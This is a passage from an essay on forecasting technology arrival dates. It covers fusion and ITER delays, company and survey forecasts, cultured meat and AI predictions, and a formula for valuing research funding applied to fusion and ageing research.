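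| Heat removal | Enough heat to drive a turbine, without disturbing the reaction | No experiment has been connected to a generator |
| Cost | Perhaps $8,000 per kilowatt of capacity by 2050 | No plant exists to measure |

In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, the physicist Arianna Gleason points out that the laser facility in the first row fires one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second.

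Experts don't agree on which sub-problem will take longest. Gleason told Gizmodo that it was materials. Shutaro Takeda, who co-founded a fusion engineering company, said it was getting all the parts to work together, and the head of another company blamed a lack of money. This disagreement is a reason to expect a lot of merge bias, since several sub-problems could plausibly be the last one solved.

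### Forty years of "X years away"

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They searched academic databases for statements about when fusion would be ready, found 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022, and recorded the number of years each one gave. They then fitted curves to the numbers, separately for the first fusion power on a grid and the first commercial plant. Adding the wait to the year of the forecast gives the date that researchers expected:

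| Year of forecast | First grid power was said to be | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years away | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years away | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years away | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years away | 2040 |

So the joke is wrong, but the record isn't very reassuring. Between 1992 and 2012, the expected date became 29 years later. It did not change over the next ten years, which is what should happen if the forecasts are sound and work goes to plan.

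The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak. A straight line fitted to the grid-power forecasts has no statistically significant slope. The curve that Takeda and colleagues preferred fits better, but it would put fusion zero years away in both 1981 and 2031, so it is unsuitable for extrapolation.

About a dozen of the 45 entries just repeat the joke. Takeda and colleagues counted these as real forecasts, reasoning that writers choose which version to quote. Nearly all are in the commercial group, where the joke's figure is 50 years in entries from 1996 to 2011, 40 years in 2014 and 2015, and mostly 30 years from 2018. Some of the apparent acceleration towards a commercial plant therefore comes from a change in how people tell the joke.

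The review measures what researchers expected, and few of the forecast dates in it have passed. A 2005 paper gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 paper put commercial fusion electricity at probably ten years away. Both were too early. Some papers gave only a minimum, such as "at least" 20 or 25 years, and those forecasts have held up.

Until a technology arrives, every forecast whose date has passed predicted too early a date, and we can't yet identify the forecasts that predicted too late a date. Fusion's record would therefore look optimistic even if half of all fusion forecasts eventually turned out to be too pessimistic. To find out which way forecasters usually err, we also need to look at technologies that have arrived.

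### ITER's schedule

ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in France, provides a cleaner record of forecasts because the project has published several dates for the same milestones. It should release 500 megawatts of heat for up to ten minutes at a $Q$ of 10, but won't generate electricity. The earlier dates below come from TRT World's *Work begins to assemble France's global nuclear fusion device*. The later ones come from IEA and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?* (2026), except the 2034 date for the first experiments, which comes from Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026).

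| Schedule | First plasma | Full fusion power |
|---|---|---|
| An early plan | 2020 | 2023 |
| End of 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| From July 2024 | 2033 or 2034 | 2039 |

At the end of 2016, ITER's first plasma was expected in nine years. In July 2024, it was still expected in about nine years. Over those seven and a half years, the expected date for full power slipped by only four years, so a forecaster who looked only at first plasma would wrongly conclude that the project had made no progress.

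Much of ITER's latest delay came from a sub-problem that fusion physicists would not have expected. According to Sözcü, leak tests in late 2021 led engineers to cracks in a heat shield's cooling pipes, caused by a combination of mechanical stress and chlorine residue from silver plating. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted an installed section of the reactor back out of the pit. The delay will cost about €5 billion.

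World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had since installed the sixth of ITER's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule, with the last due in about a year. Earlier in 2026, Techniques de l'Ingénieur had given the end of the year as the target for all nine, so how early ITER is running depends on which schedule is used. This progress is mild evidence that the 2024 plan was more realistic than its predecessors, but it is little evidence about 2039, because most of the uncertain work starts after the machine is complete.

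### What a buyer of fusion power should infer

Companies and governments have announced much earlier dates than ITER's history would suggest:

| Who | Announced milestone |
|---|---|
| Helion | "Initial operations" of a power plant in 2028 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Test reactor switched on in 2027, plant on the grid in the early 2030s |
| TAE Technologies | Output suitable for generating electricity in the early 2030s |
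| US government roadmap | Commercial power on the grid by the mid-2030s |
| South Korea | Demonstration reactor by 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Prototype power plant by 2040 |
| ITER's member governments | Demonstration plants around 2050 |

Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports a trade association's survey of 56 fusion companies, in which 71% expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. In 2021 over two thirds had expected fusion on the grid in the 2030s, so the expected date has not changed in five years. But the sample has changed a lot. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) puts the number surveyed in 2021 at 23 (Physics World gives 35), and notes that three companies have withdrawn since last year. If a company gives up, its forecast disappears from the survey, and the average answer stays optimistic.

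Helion's date matters most to a buyer because Microsoft is relying on it. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft under what the Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025) describes as the first power purchase agreement for fusion. In February 2026 Helion's chief executive still spoke of "getting reliable power onto the grid by 2028", according to POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. By September, Helion had removed a prediction of electricity by 2028 from its website and promised only "initial operations", a term it didn't define, according to Neuhauser's *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). A Helion executive said that the full 50 megawatts would not come in 2028.

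The goal for Helion's prototype changed in a similar way. Helion first said that, as soon as 2024, the prototype could generate more electricity than it consumed. The stated goal is now to generate electricity from fusion, which the prototype could do while consuming far more than it produced. In papers published in 2026, two physicists questioned whether Helion's approach can work at all. Helion replies that its design recovers energy much more efficiently than they assume.

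A buyer should first check which event the date refers to. A Helion executive said the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028. Neuhauser notes that it is unclear whether this includes supplying any electricity, so Helion might meet the deadline without delivering usable power to Microsoft.

Companies usually announce the date they would meet if the money arrived and every experiment worked, so that date belongs near the early end of the range of possible dates. Investors and customers also hear most about the companies with the earliest dates. The IEA counts more than 80 fusion start-ups, and even if their estimates were right on average, the earliest of 80 would probably be much too early.

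Spending is somewhat better evidence than an announcement. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has ordered superconducting tape for its first power plant (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026), although its test reactor hasn't run yet. The order shows that the company believes its own date, but not that the test reactor will work.

A buyer needs power from a particular supplier, but industry surveys cover the first plant anywhere. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of delivering by 2035, the chance that at least one delivers is 41%, but a buyer with a single contract still has a 10% chance of getting its power. Microsoft seems to understand this risk. Helion must pay it penalties for lateness, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*, and Microsoft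 says it is bringing its own power to the site even if fusion fails.

### Cultured meat

Predictions about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, give a better idea of how often companies meet their dates, because many of those dates have already passed. Neil Dullaghan collected 273 predictions for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021). Most came from companies, and 186 were from a list compiled by the magazine *Mother Jones*. Of the 84 that had come due, 9 were right and 75 were wrong. Another 40 were due by the end of 2021 and looked likely to fail too.

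Nine correct predictions out of 84 is a success rate of about 11%. This probably understates the accuracy of the whole set, because it mostly covers the predictions with the earliest dates. But those are also the predictions a buyer or investor is most likely to hear. The rate also depends on what counts as success. When a restaurant in Singapore began selling cultured chicken in December 2020, the product was "on the market" but far from being "in supermarkets".

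### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasts of energy costs have mostly erred the other way. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, tested two ways of forecasting the costs of six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One was to ask experts for a range. The other was to extend past trends, assuming that cost falls by a constant percentage either each year or with every doubling of the total amount built. The trend forecasts used only data available at various past dates.

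The experts and the trend models both underestimated progress for almost every technology. The models still did better, mainly because their ranges were wider. The actual cost fell within the models' 5th to 95th percentile range much more often than within the experts'. Such a range should contain the actual cost nine times in ten, so the experts were much too confident.

A modest error in the estimated rate of progress can cause a large error in the forecast date. Suppose a technology becomes competitive when its cost has halved. This takes 13.5 years if the cost falls 5% a year, but only about 4.3 years if it falls 15% a year.

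These technologies already worked, and factories were making more of them every year, so forecasters could extend a cost trend. Fusion has no such trend because nobody has built a fusion power plant. The example of solar panels is therefore a good reason to expect fusion's cost to fall quickly if companies ever build plants in large numbers, but not to expect fusion to arrive early.

Surveys of AI researchers also suggest dates that were too late. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, which asked 2,778 researchers questions that 738 had answered in 2022. These are the expected dates for an even chance of each milestone:

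| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

In the six years before that, the first date had moved by only one year. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of the later change. The forecasts for both milestones can't be checked yet, but the earlier figure didn't have a firm basis if the group's median could move 13 years in one year.

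In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts that had come due. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. The same people were too optimistic about some climate technologies, including the cost of hydrogen made with clean electricity, so a general habit of optimism or pessimism can't explain both errors.

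The 2025 expert panel's median forecast for the Millennium Prize problems, described earlier, was also too late. But AI progressing faster than people expected could explain all of these misses, so they may count as only one or two independent surprises.

### Scoring large sets of old forecasts

Researchers who study a single technology may have picked it because its forecasts were memorable. Reviews that score a whole list of forecasts reduce this risk. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked which of the hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967 had happened by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Forecasters had a strong, steady trend to extend in computing, but mostly lacked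 one in the other fields.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts on nine attributes, including the method and how far ahead they looked. Only those two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. But forecasts from experts were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened, and Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This fits fusion quite well, since experts may be right that it is possible even though forecasts of its arrival date have been wrong for decades.

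Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, explains why even the large reviews support only tentative conclusions. Many old forecasts are too vague to score without guessing what the forecaster meant. Most give no probability, so a miss could be a bad forecast or an unlucky one. Few both look ahead ten years or more and come from people who were clearly trying to be accurate. A reviewer who keeps only the clear forecasts can score them more reliably, but they come from a smaller and probably unusual group of forecasters.

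Combining many people's forecasts reduces some of these errors. The squared error of an average forecast cannot exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel, so if ten forecasters expect a technology between 2040 and 2060 and it arrives in 2030, their average is still at least ten years late. The 2022 survey combined hundreds of answers about AI, and the median in the next year's survey was still 13 years earlier.

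Based on the available evidence, I expect a developer's own date for a first-of-its-kind machine to be too early. I also expect an outsider's forecast for a technology with a fast, established trend to be too late, but I am much less confident about this. The stated ranges are usually too narrow in both cases.

### Widening a distribution with past errors

A forecaster can use this record by collecting past forecasts from similar people about similar technologies and dividing each actual wait by the predicted wait. A ratio of 2 means the technology took twice as long as predicted.

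Forecasts that are still unfulfilled have to stay in the set, with their ratios of actual to forecast time counted as minimums, for the same reason as the unsolved conjectures earlier. In 1968, Rose forecast that fusion would reach the grid within 35 years. So far 58 years have passed, so the ratio is at least 1.7. In 2016, ITER forecast first plasma in nine years. Its current plan implies at least 17, a ratio of about 1.9 if there are no further delays.

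Suppose a company says in 2026 that its plant will supply power in eight years. If company dates for fusion are about as reliable as those for cultured meat, there is roughly a 10% chance of arrival by the promised date, which puts the 10th percentile of the ratio at 1. The median of 2 and 90th percentile of 4 used here are assumptions, though the fusion cases make the median look reasonable. The middle column below multiplies the eight years by each ratio. The last column adds a 20% chance that the plant never supplies power and uses a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios) for the remaining 80%.

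| | Plant certain to arrive eventually | 20% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the promised date | 10% | 8% |
| 10% chance reached | year 8 | year 9 |
| Median | year 16 | year 19 |
| 90% chance reached | year 32 | at no date |

This correction makes the forecast later as well as wider, so it suits forecasts with a known optimistic bias. If past errors went both ways, the forecaster should widen the range without moving its centre. Suppose a group's 80% ranges have contained the right answer only half the time. On a bell curve, an 80% range is about 1.9 times as wide as a 50% range, so the group should make its ranges about 1.9 times as wide. Working with ratios is again better, since a wait can't be negative. A stated range of 10 to 20 years then becomes roughly 7 to 27.

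Both corrections need a reasonable number of past cases. With only five, one unusual project can change the answer a lot, so a forecaster should use a wider range than the five suggest. The corrections can also count the same delay twice. If a model built from sub-problems already includes time for undiscovered obstacles, multiplying its dates by a ratio of 2 adds time for them again. Forecasters should apply the ratio to the kind of forecast it was calculated from, such as a company's announced date.

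Past ratios may also be too pessimistic for work that AI now speeds up, such as reactor design. Forecasters can still apply them in full to building and testing a reactor, where most of ITER's recent problems arose.

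## What funding buys is an earlier date

Suppose a fusion plant would first sell power in 2060 on current plans, and in 2058 if a new donor joined in. The donor would be responsible for two extra years of fusion power, because the rest would have come anyway. Cotton-Barratt treats this as the normal case. People will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra money mainly brings the solution forward, by an amount called the speed-up.

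This way of valuing research suits solutions that people keep using year after year, but not one-off benefits, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message.

### From one dollar to a speed-up

If someone spends an extra dollar on a problem today, everyone else has to spend one dollar less before total effort reaches the problem's difficulty. Let $R(n)$ be annual spending in year $n$, when the solution would otherwise have come. Funders would take $1/R(n)$ years to spend a dollar that year, so the solution comes $1/R(n)$ years earlier. At $5 billion a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by about six thousandths of a second, and an extra billion dollars brings it forward by about ten weeks.

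If having the solution for a year is worth $B$, the extra dollar is worth $B/R(n)$. Nobody knows $n$, so the next step is to average over all the years in which the solution might come, weighting each by its probability $p(n)$:

$$\sum_n p(n)\,\frac{B}{R(n)}$$

This works with any forecast. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a forecaster can calculate $1/R(n)$ for the arrival year in each run, count runs in which the technology never arrives as zero, and average the results.

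To get a shorter formula, Cotton-Barratt adds three assumptions. Spending grows by a constant fraction $f$ a year, so $R(n)=R(1+f)^n$, where $R$ is spending now. Difficulty has a log-uniform distribution up to some bound, which gives the constant yearly chance of arrival derived earlier, $p/N$ for each of $N$ years. And a year of the solution has the same present value whenever it comes, which is roughly true if the benefit grows with the economy. The sum becomes

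$$\frac{pB}{NR}\left(1+\frac{1}{1+f}+\frac{1}{(1+f)^2}+\dots\right)$$

When $f$ is small, the series in brackets adds up to about $1/f$, and $N$ is about $\log(y/z)/f$. The growth rate cancels, leaving

$$\frac{pB}{R\log(y/z)}$$

- $B$ is the benefit of having the solution for one year.
- $R$ is all the effort now going into the problem each year, in dollars, researcher-years or any other unit. The answer is the benefit per extra unit.
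- $z$ is the total effort so far, and $y$ is the upper bound on difficulty.
- $p$ is the probability of a solution by the time total effort reaches $y$.
- The logarithm is the natural one.

The growth rate drops out because it has two opposite effects. Faster growth brings the likely arrival dates closer, but it also makes today's dollar a smaller share of spending when the solution arrives. (The series really stops after $N$ years, which lowers the result by the fraction $z/y$. If the upper bound is 100 times the effort so far, that is only 1%.)

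Much of the value of funding comes from the chance of an early solution. With 5% annual growth and an upper bound of 100 times the effort so far, the solution could come at any time in the next 94 years, but half the value of a dollar comes from the chance of a solution in the first 14. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* therefore advises using its formula only if people could plausibly solve the problem in the next decade or two. If a solution were impossible for the first 20 years, and we spread the same total probability evenly over the other 74, a dollar would be worth less than half as much.

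### The fusion example

Cotton-Barratt tries the formula on fusion. A quick search had turned up spending of $1.5 billion a year, which the example raises to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. The yearly benefit is a guess of $1,000 billion, a bit over 1% of the world economy. There is a 50% chance of success by the time people have put in 100 times the effort so far. The return on an extra dollar is then

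$$\frac{0.5\times \$1{,}000\text{ billion}}{\$5\text{ billion}\times 4.6}\approx \$22$$

In terms of time, an extra $1 billion brings fusion forward by about 8 days on average, and each day is worth $2.7 billion.

Cotton-Barratt concludes that the world may be spending much too little on fusion and that a more careful calculation could be worthwhile. The modelling assumptions probably cause an error of no more than a factor of two or three. I worry more about the $1,000 billion figure, which should measure how much better off people are with fusion than with whatever they would use instead. Cheap solar power and batteries could make that difference small. If it is $100 billion, the return falls to about $2.

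Slow adoption need not reduce the value of an earlier arrival. Suppose fusion delivers 20% of its full yearly benefit in its first year, 60% in its second and 100% from then on. If it arrives a year sooner, people gain 20% of a year's benefit in the first year, 40% in the second and 40% in the third, for a total of one full year's benefit. This holds for any pattern of adoption, as long as the whole pattern shifts earlier with the arrival date. It fails if something else, such as a shortage of grid connections, would delay adoption until the same date.

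The $22 return applies only to the next dollar, since the return falls as annual spending rises. Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb is that a society funding all the work itself should spend about $pB/\log(y/z)$ a year, here $109 billion. At that level, another dollar of research brings about a dollar of benefit. Nobody could spend 22 times the current budget well at short notice, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much more funding could be justified.

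### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours have compared causes informally by asking how big a problem is, how few resources already go into it, and how much progress more resources would bring. Cotton-Barratt points out that the formula has the same three parts, with scale as $B$, neglectedness as $1/R$, and tractability as $p/\log(y/z)$.

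*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives definitions that make the three factors multiply properly:

- Scale is the good done for each percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from each extra dollar.

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per dollar. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the test, and takes the match as some evidence that the test is sound. But any estimate of good per dollar can be split into these three factors, so the match is fairly weak evidence. The formula is more useful for putting a number on tractability, which people had judged by intuition.

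Tractability also turns out to vary less than people might expect, because the upper bound on difficulty appears only inside a logarithm. Here is the fusion example with different upper bounds and everything else unchanged:

| Upper bound, as a multiple of the effort so far | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| 10 | $43 |
| 100 | $22 |
| 1,000 | $14 |
| 10,000 | $11 |

Making the upper bound a thousand times higher cuts the return by a factor of four. Overestimating the benefit or underestimating current spending by a factor of ten makes the estimated return ten times too high. The lower sensitivity to difficulty is useful because forecasters usually know least about difficulty, while they can at least look up some of the spending. The logarithm does not reduce the effect of errors in $p$. If the chance that fusion is feasible within the bound is 5% instead of 50%, the return falls to about $2.

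*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses similar reasoning to argue that two problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. Its typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved when total resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and most problems that can be solved at all are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and funders seldom find one still unsolved. The fusion example, with a 7.5% chance per doubling, is close to typical.

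### Ageing research

Estimates for ageing research depend heavily on what counts as spending and success. *Cost-Effectiveness of Aging Research* (Hourglass Magazine, 2018) applies Cotton-Barratt's formula to a treatment that delays age-related disease by ten years from the age of 50, so that a 70-year-old would have the disease risk of a 60-year-old. Sarah Constantin, who wrote it, was running a nonprofit that tests anti-ageing treatments. Using global health statistics, Constantin estimated that the treatment would save about 177 million years of healthy life every year, not counting any increase in lifespan.

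Constantin put spending on ageing itself at $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion a year, and spending on all age-related diseases, including cancer and Alzheimer's, at about $104 billion. Tractability averaged 0.56. Counting all the disease research gives

$$\frac{\$104\text{ billion}}{0.56\times 177\text{ million}}\approx \$1{,}050$$

per year of healthy life. Counting only research on ageing itself gives $42. The 25-fold difference comes entirely from deciding which research to include.

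The tractability figure is very optimistic. It implies a 39% chance of success from doubling total effort, and certain success before the total reaches six times its present level. The fusion example has a tractability of 0.11. An earlier estimate for ageing, in the comments on *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, assumed a 20% chance of success within 300 times the effort so far, a tractability of only 0.035. With spending of $1 billion a year and a benefit of 250 million healthy years, that gave about $114 per healthy year. The same person's previous estimate was a couple of orders of magnitude more cost-effective.

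Spending has grown since 2018. Longevity.Technology's *Longevity biotech investment 2026* (2026) counts about $5.7 billion of private investment in longevity companies in 2025, which is above Constantin's range for public and private spending combined. Another $3.7 billion followed in the first quarter of 2026, though $1.5 billion of it came from a single deal. Such counts depend on loose definitions. Lifespan Research Institute's *Longevity Investment More Than Doubled to $8.5bn in 2024* (2025) includes a $200 million investment in a smart ring maker in its $8.5 billion total for 2024.

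Public spending is hard to count too. The US National Institutes of Health didn't track its funding for the biology of ageing until Congress told it to start, according to AFAR (2024), a group that campaigned for the change. A4LI's *Realigning for Impact* (2026) says some of the relevant work is still effectively invisible in the agency's budget because it appears under disease headings.

I use $8 billion a year below as a rough current figure for research on ageing itself. Constantin's estimate of the benefit is unchanged throughout:

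| Annual spending counted | Cost per healthy year, tractability 0.56 | Cost per healthy year, tractability 0.035 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.2 billion (implied by Constantin's $42) | $42 | $670 |
| $8 billion | $81 | $1,290 |
| $104 billion | $1,050 | $16,800 |

For comparison, Constantin cites an estimate, made with the same model, of about $8,000 per healthy year for medical research as a whole. Research on age-related diseases is a large part of medical research, so I find it hard to believe that it is nearly eight times as cost-effective as the whole. The tractability figure probably explains much of the gap.

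### Comparing ageing research with the best charities

Constantin judged ageing research competitive with malaria nets, which cost $437.50 per healthy year according to the article. But the GiveWell figures it quotes, $1,965 for about eight healthy years, work out to $246 per year. Both numbers are now out of date.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 for grants made between 2022 and 2024. If a child who survives gains 60 healthy years, that is $58 to $92 per healthy year. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would now accept health grants that save a healthy year for $100. It previously required twice as much per dollar. It equates the new threshold to roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, the value of giving cash to very poor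 people. GiveWell requires grants to reach 6 times the benchmark, or about $75 per healthy year on that conversion. Its 2025 grants averaged 16 times the benchmark, or about $28.

With $8 billion of spending and Constantin's estimate of tractability, ageing research costs $81 per healthy year. That is about the most these funders would pay, and nearly three times GiveWell's 2025 average. With the lower tractability estimate, the cost is at least ten times the funders' limit. GiveWell calls its own estimates extremely rough and warns against taking them literally, even though the evidence for its charities is far better than the evidence for any forecast about ageing.

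The comparison changes if success means defeating ageing altogether. Replying to Constantin, Emanuele Ascani argued that the main benefit lies in sooner reaching "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy every year. About 100,000 people a day die of age-related causes, so Ascani estimates that each year sooner would save 36.5 million lives. Each person saved would gain about 1,000 healthy years, roughly the average lifespan if people kept dying at the rate of today's young adults, about one in a thousand a year. The total is about 200 times Constantin's estimate of the benefit.

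A 2026 essay, *Why effective altruists ought to consider donating to hasten*, compares deaths prevented instead. Slightly more than one person a second dies of age-related causes, so a $5,500 donation to ageing research prevents about as many deaths as the same donation to malaria nets if it brings the defeat of ageing forward by one second. At that price, a year costs $173 billion. The essay asserts that this sum would buy at least a year, but doesn't show how anyone could know. A commenter on an earlier version, *Should effective altruists fund aging research*, objected that it assumed the one-second figure, and the author admitted that the revision wouldn't address this.

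Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a way to check the figure, since the price of a year's speed-up is $R\log(y/z)/p$. With $8 billion of annual spending and a 20% chance of success within 300 times the effort so far, a year costs about $228 billion, not far from the essay's number. But with Constantin's tractability it costs $14 billion, and if all research on age-related disease counts as spending, the less optimistic tractability puts it at about $3 trillion. (These are prices for small additions. Anyone who tried to spend $228 billion at once would get less than a year for it.)

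At $228 billion a year, each death postponed costs about $6,250 and each healthy year about $6. These figures assume a 20% chance of success, which might be reasonable for a ten-year delay in disease but is too high for defeating ageing, which is much harder. The benefit Ascani estimates is so large that even with a 1.25% chance, each healthy year would cost $100. A funder's decision therefore depends heavily on whether they believe in thousand-year lives and value the later centuries as much as the first decades.

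### When other funders respond

The formula assumes that the extra dollar doesn't change anyone else's spending until the problem is solved. After that, the money that others would still have spent on it is free for something else. If the solution comes in year $n$, each freed dollar has a present value of $V/(1+i)^n$, where $i$ is the interest rate and $V$ is the value of the dollar's next use relative to the original funder's best alternative. Cotton-Barratt suggests a $V$ of 0.8 for a malaria vaccine, because the freed money would probably go to good projects, though not quite the best. In the fusion example, with 5% growth and 3% interest, this adds only about 14 cents to the $22. The freed money matters more when the benefit is modest and the solution is probably close.

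Other funders may also respond much sooner. If they immediately cut their contributions by the amount a new donor gives, the research gains nothing. If they make the cut ten years later, the donor still gets the benefit of any solution that comes in those ten years. For fusion with 5% growth, that preserves about $8 of the $22, because early solutions account for so much of the value. In both cases the other funders can spend the money they withdraw elsewhere, so the donor has partly paid for whatever they choose next.

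Large funders watch each other. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion mainly because it expected more money from other sources in later years. It also said it would consider moving money if its standard for grants and GiveWell's diverged. A donor who fills a gap that such a funder would otherwise have filled is in effect supporting that funder's next-best grant.

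A small study that gives a neglected idea its first good evidence may also attract much more money from other funders than the study cost. The formula's answer could therefore be too high or too low, so a donor should ask what other funders are likely to do before and after the work.

### When more money doesn't bring more progress

Doubling a field's budget doesn't double the number of good researchers. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* suggests allowing for this with an elasticity, which measures how much useful work increases when spending does. If 10% more money produces only 5% more useful work, the return on fusion falls from $22 to $11.

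Sometimes the researchers are ready and money is the constraint. Science|Business' *Anti-ageing therapies* describes a planned trial of whether the drug metformin slows ageing. The trial needed about $8 million a year for four to five years, and without more money its organisers expected to test fewer patients. A donor can directly estimate the value of filling a gap like this, which is better than relying on an average for the whole field.

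Research funding has no effect on some other obstacles. Buntz (2026) reports in *Longevity biotech learned to speak pharma's language. Now the field is maturing* that the US drug regulator doesn't recognise ageing as a condition that a drug can treat, so it has no route for approving a drug for ageing. Companies test their drugs against particular diseases instead. A fixed delay after the research, such as a five-year trial, doesn't reduce the speed-up, because finishing the research a month sooner lets the trial start and end a month sooner. But if a treatment is ready before regulators have created a way to approve it, finishing the research sooner doesn't get it approved any sooner.

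Progress may also depend on other fields. One reader of Constantin's article objected that a well-known programme for defeating ageing includes curing cancer and needs major advances in stem cells and genetic engineering. Constantin agreed that stem cells and genetic engineering are important, but argued that most cancer research does little for ageing. She added that specialists in ageing had made the most striking recent advance, drugs that clear worn-out cells.

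If the treatment needs work from several fields, $R$ should include the relevant part of all their budgets. Extra money for one field may not bring the arrival date forward if another field finishes later. If researchers tackle three equally hard sub-problems in parallel, each has a one in three chance of being solved last, so money spent on one at random has a two in three chance of not bringing the date forward.

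Under the same formula, AI could reduce the value of today's research. Suppose that from year 10 it makes each dollar of fusion research ten times as productive. Researchers could then do the work that a dollar buys today for ten cents, so they would reach the solution almost as soon without today's dollar. With 5% growth in spending, the return on that dollar falls from $22 to about $12. Most of the $12 comes from the chance of a solution in the first ten years.

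### When arrival isn't assured

The formula uses $p$ to account for the chance that a technology is impossible, so the estimated return on a perpetual motion machine is close to zero however valuable the machine would be. Cotton-Barratt adds a separate correction for problems that may be solvable but certainly won't be solved soon, such as sending people to other stars. For these problems, the formula could greatly overestimate the return even with a reasonable upper bound, because the next few doublings of effort have almost no chance of success.

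*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar exception for problems that nobody knows how to approach. Even if physics allows teleportation, researchers would first have to discover the relevant physics, and they can't tell which work would lead there. A commenter on the post gives covid vaccines as another exception. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million was never going to produce a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. When people know roughly what the work will cost, they should use that estimate instead of a log-uniform distribution.

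The formula can also underestimate the value of funding, because it leaves out the chance that extra money keeps a field going when its existing funders might give up. In that situation, a funder should estimate how much the money raises the chance that the technology ever arrives, and add the value of that increase to the value of the speed-up.

Political campaigns fit the model less well, because we often have no reason to think they will eventually succeed. In the comments on *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, someone applied the formula to lobbying rich countries to admit far more migrants. The inputs were $5 billion of current effort, a yearly benefit of $2.5 trillion and a 30% chance of success within 400 times the effort so far. These give $25 per dollar, slightly better than fusion. But a law can be repealed and opponents can spend money too,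 so past effort doesn't bring success closer the way past experiments do.

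## How the spread of dates changes the value of funding

Suppose two technologies would be equally useful, would cost the same to speed up, and have the same mean wait of 20 years. One is almost certain to arrive in year 20, while the other is equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 30. If future benefits are discounted in the usual way, funding the technology with the uncertain date is worth slightly more. This assumes that the benefits continue after arrival and that the two forecasts share a mean rather than a median. If people need a solution by a deadline, uncertainty can raise or lower the value of funding.

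### Benefits that continue after arrival

A discount factor is the present value of one unit of benefit received at a later date. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the factor for a benefit $t$ years away is $e^{-0.03t}$, so a dollar in year 20 is worth about 55 cents now. Bringing the arrival date forward by one year adds about one year's benefit, so the present value of the speed-up is the yearly benefit multiplied by the discount factor for the arrival date.

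When the date is uncertain, the funder has to find the discount factor for each possible date and then average the factors. Discounting from the average date gives too low an answer, because the factor falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Arriving in year 10 instead of year 20 raises it by 0.192, while arriving in year 30 instead lowers it by only 0.142. Mathematicians call a curve with this shape convex. If $T$ is the wait and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over its possible values, a standard result called Jensen's inequality gives

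$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-0.03T}\right]\ \ge\ e^{-0.03\,\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

All three forecasts below have a mean of 20 years:

| Arrival | Average discount factor at 3% |
|---|---|
| Certain, in year 20 | 0.549 |
| Year 10 or year 30, equally likely | 0.574 |
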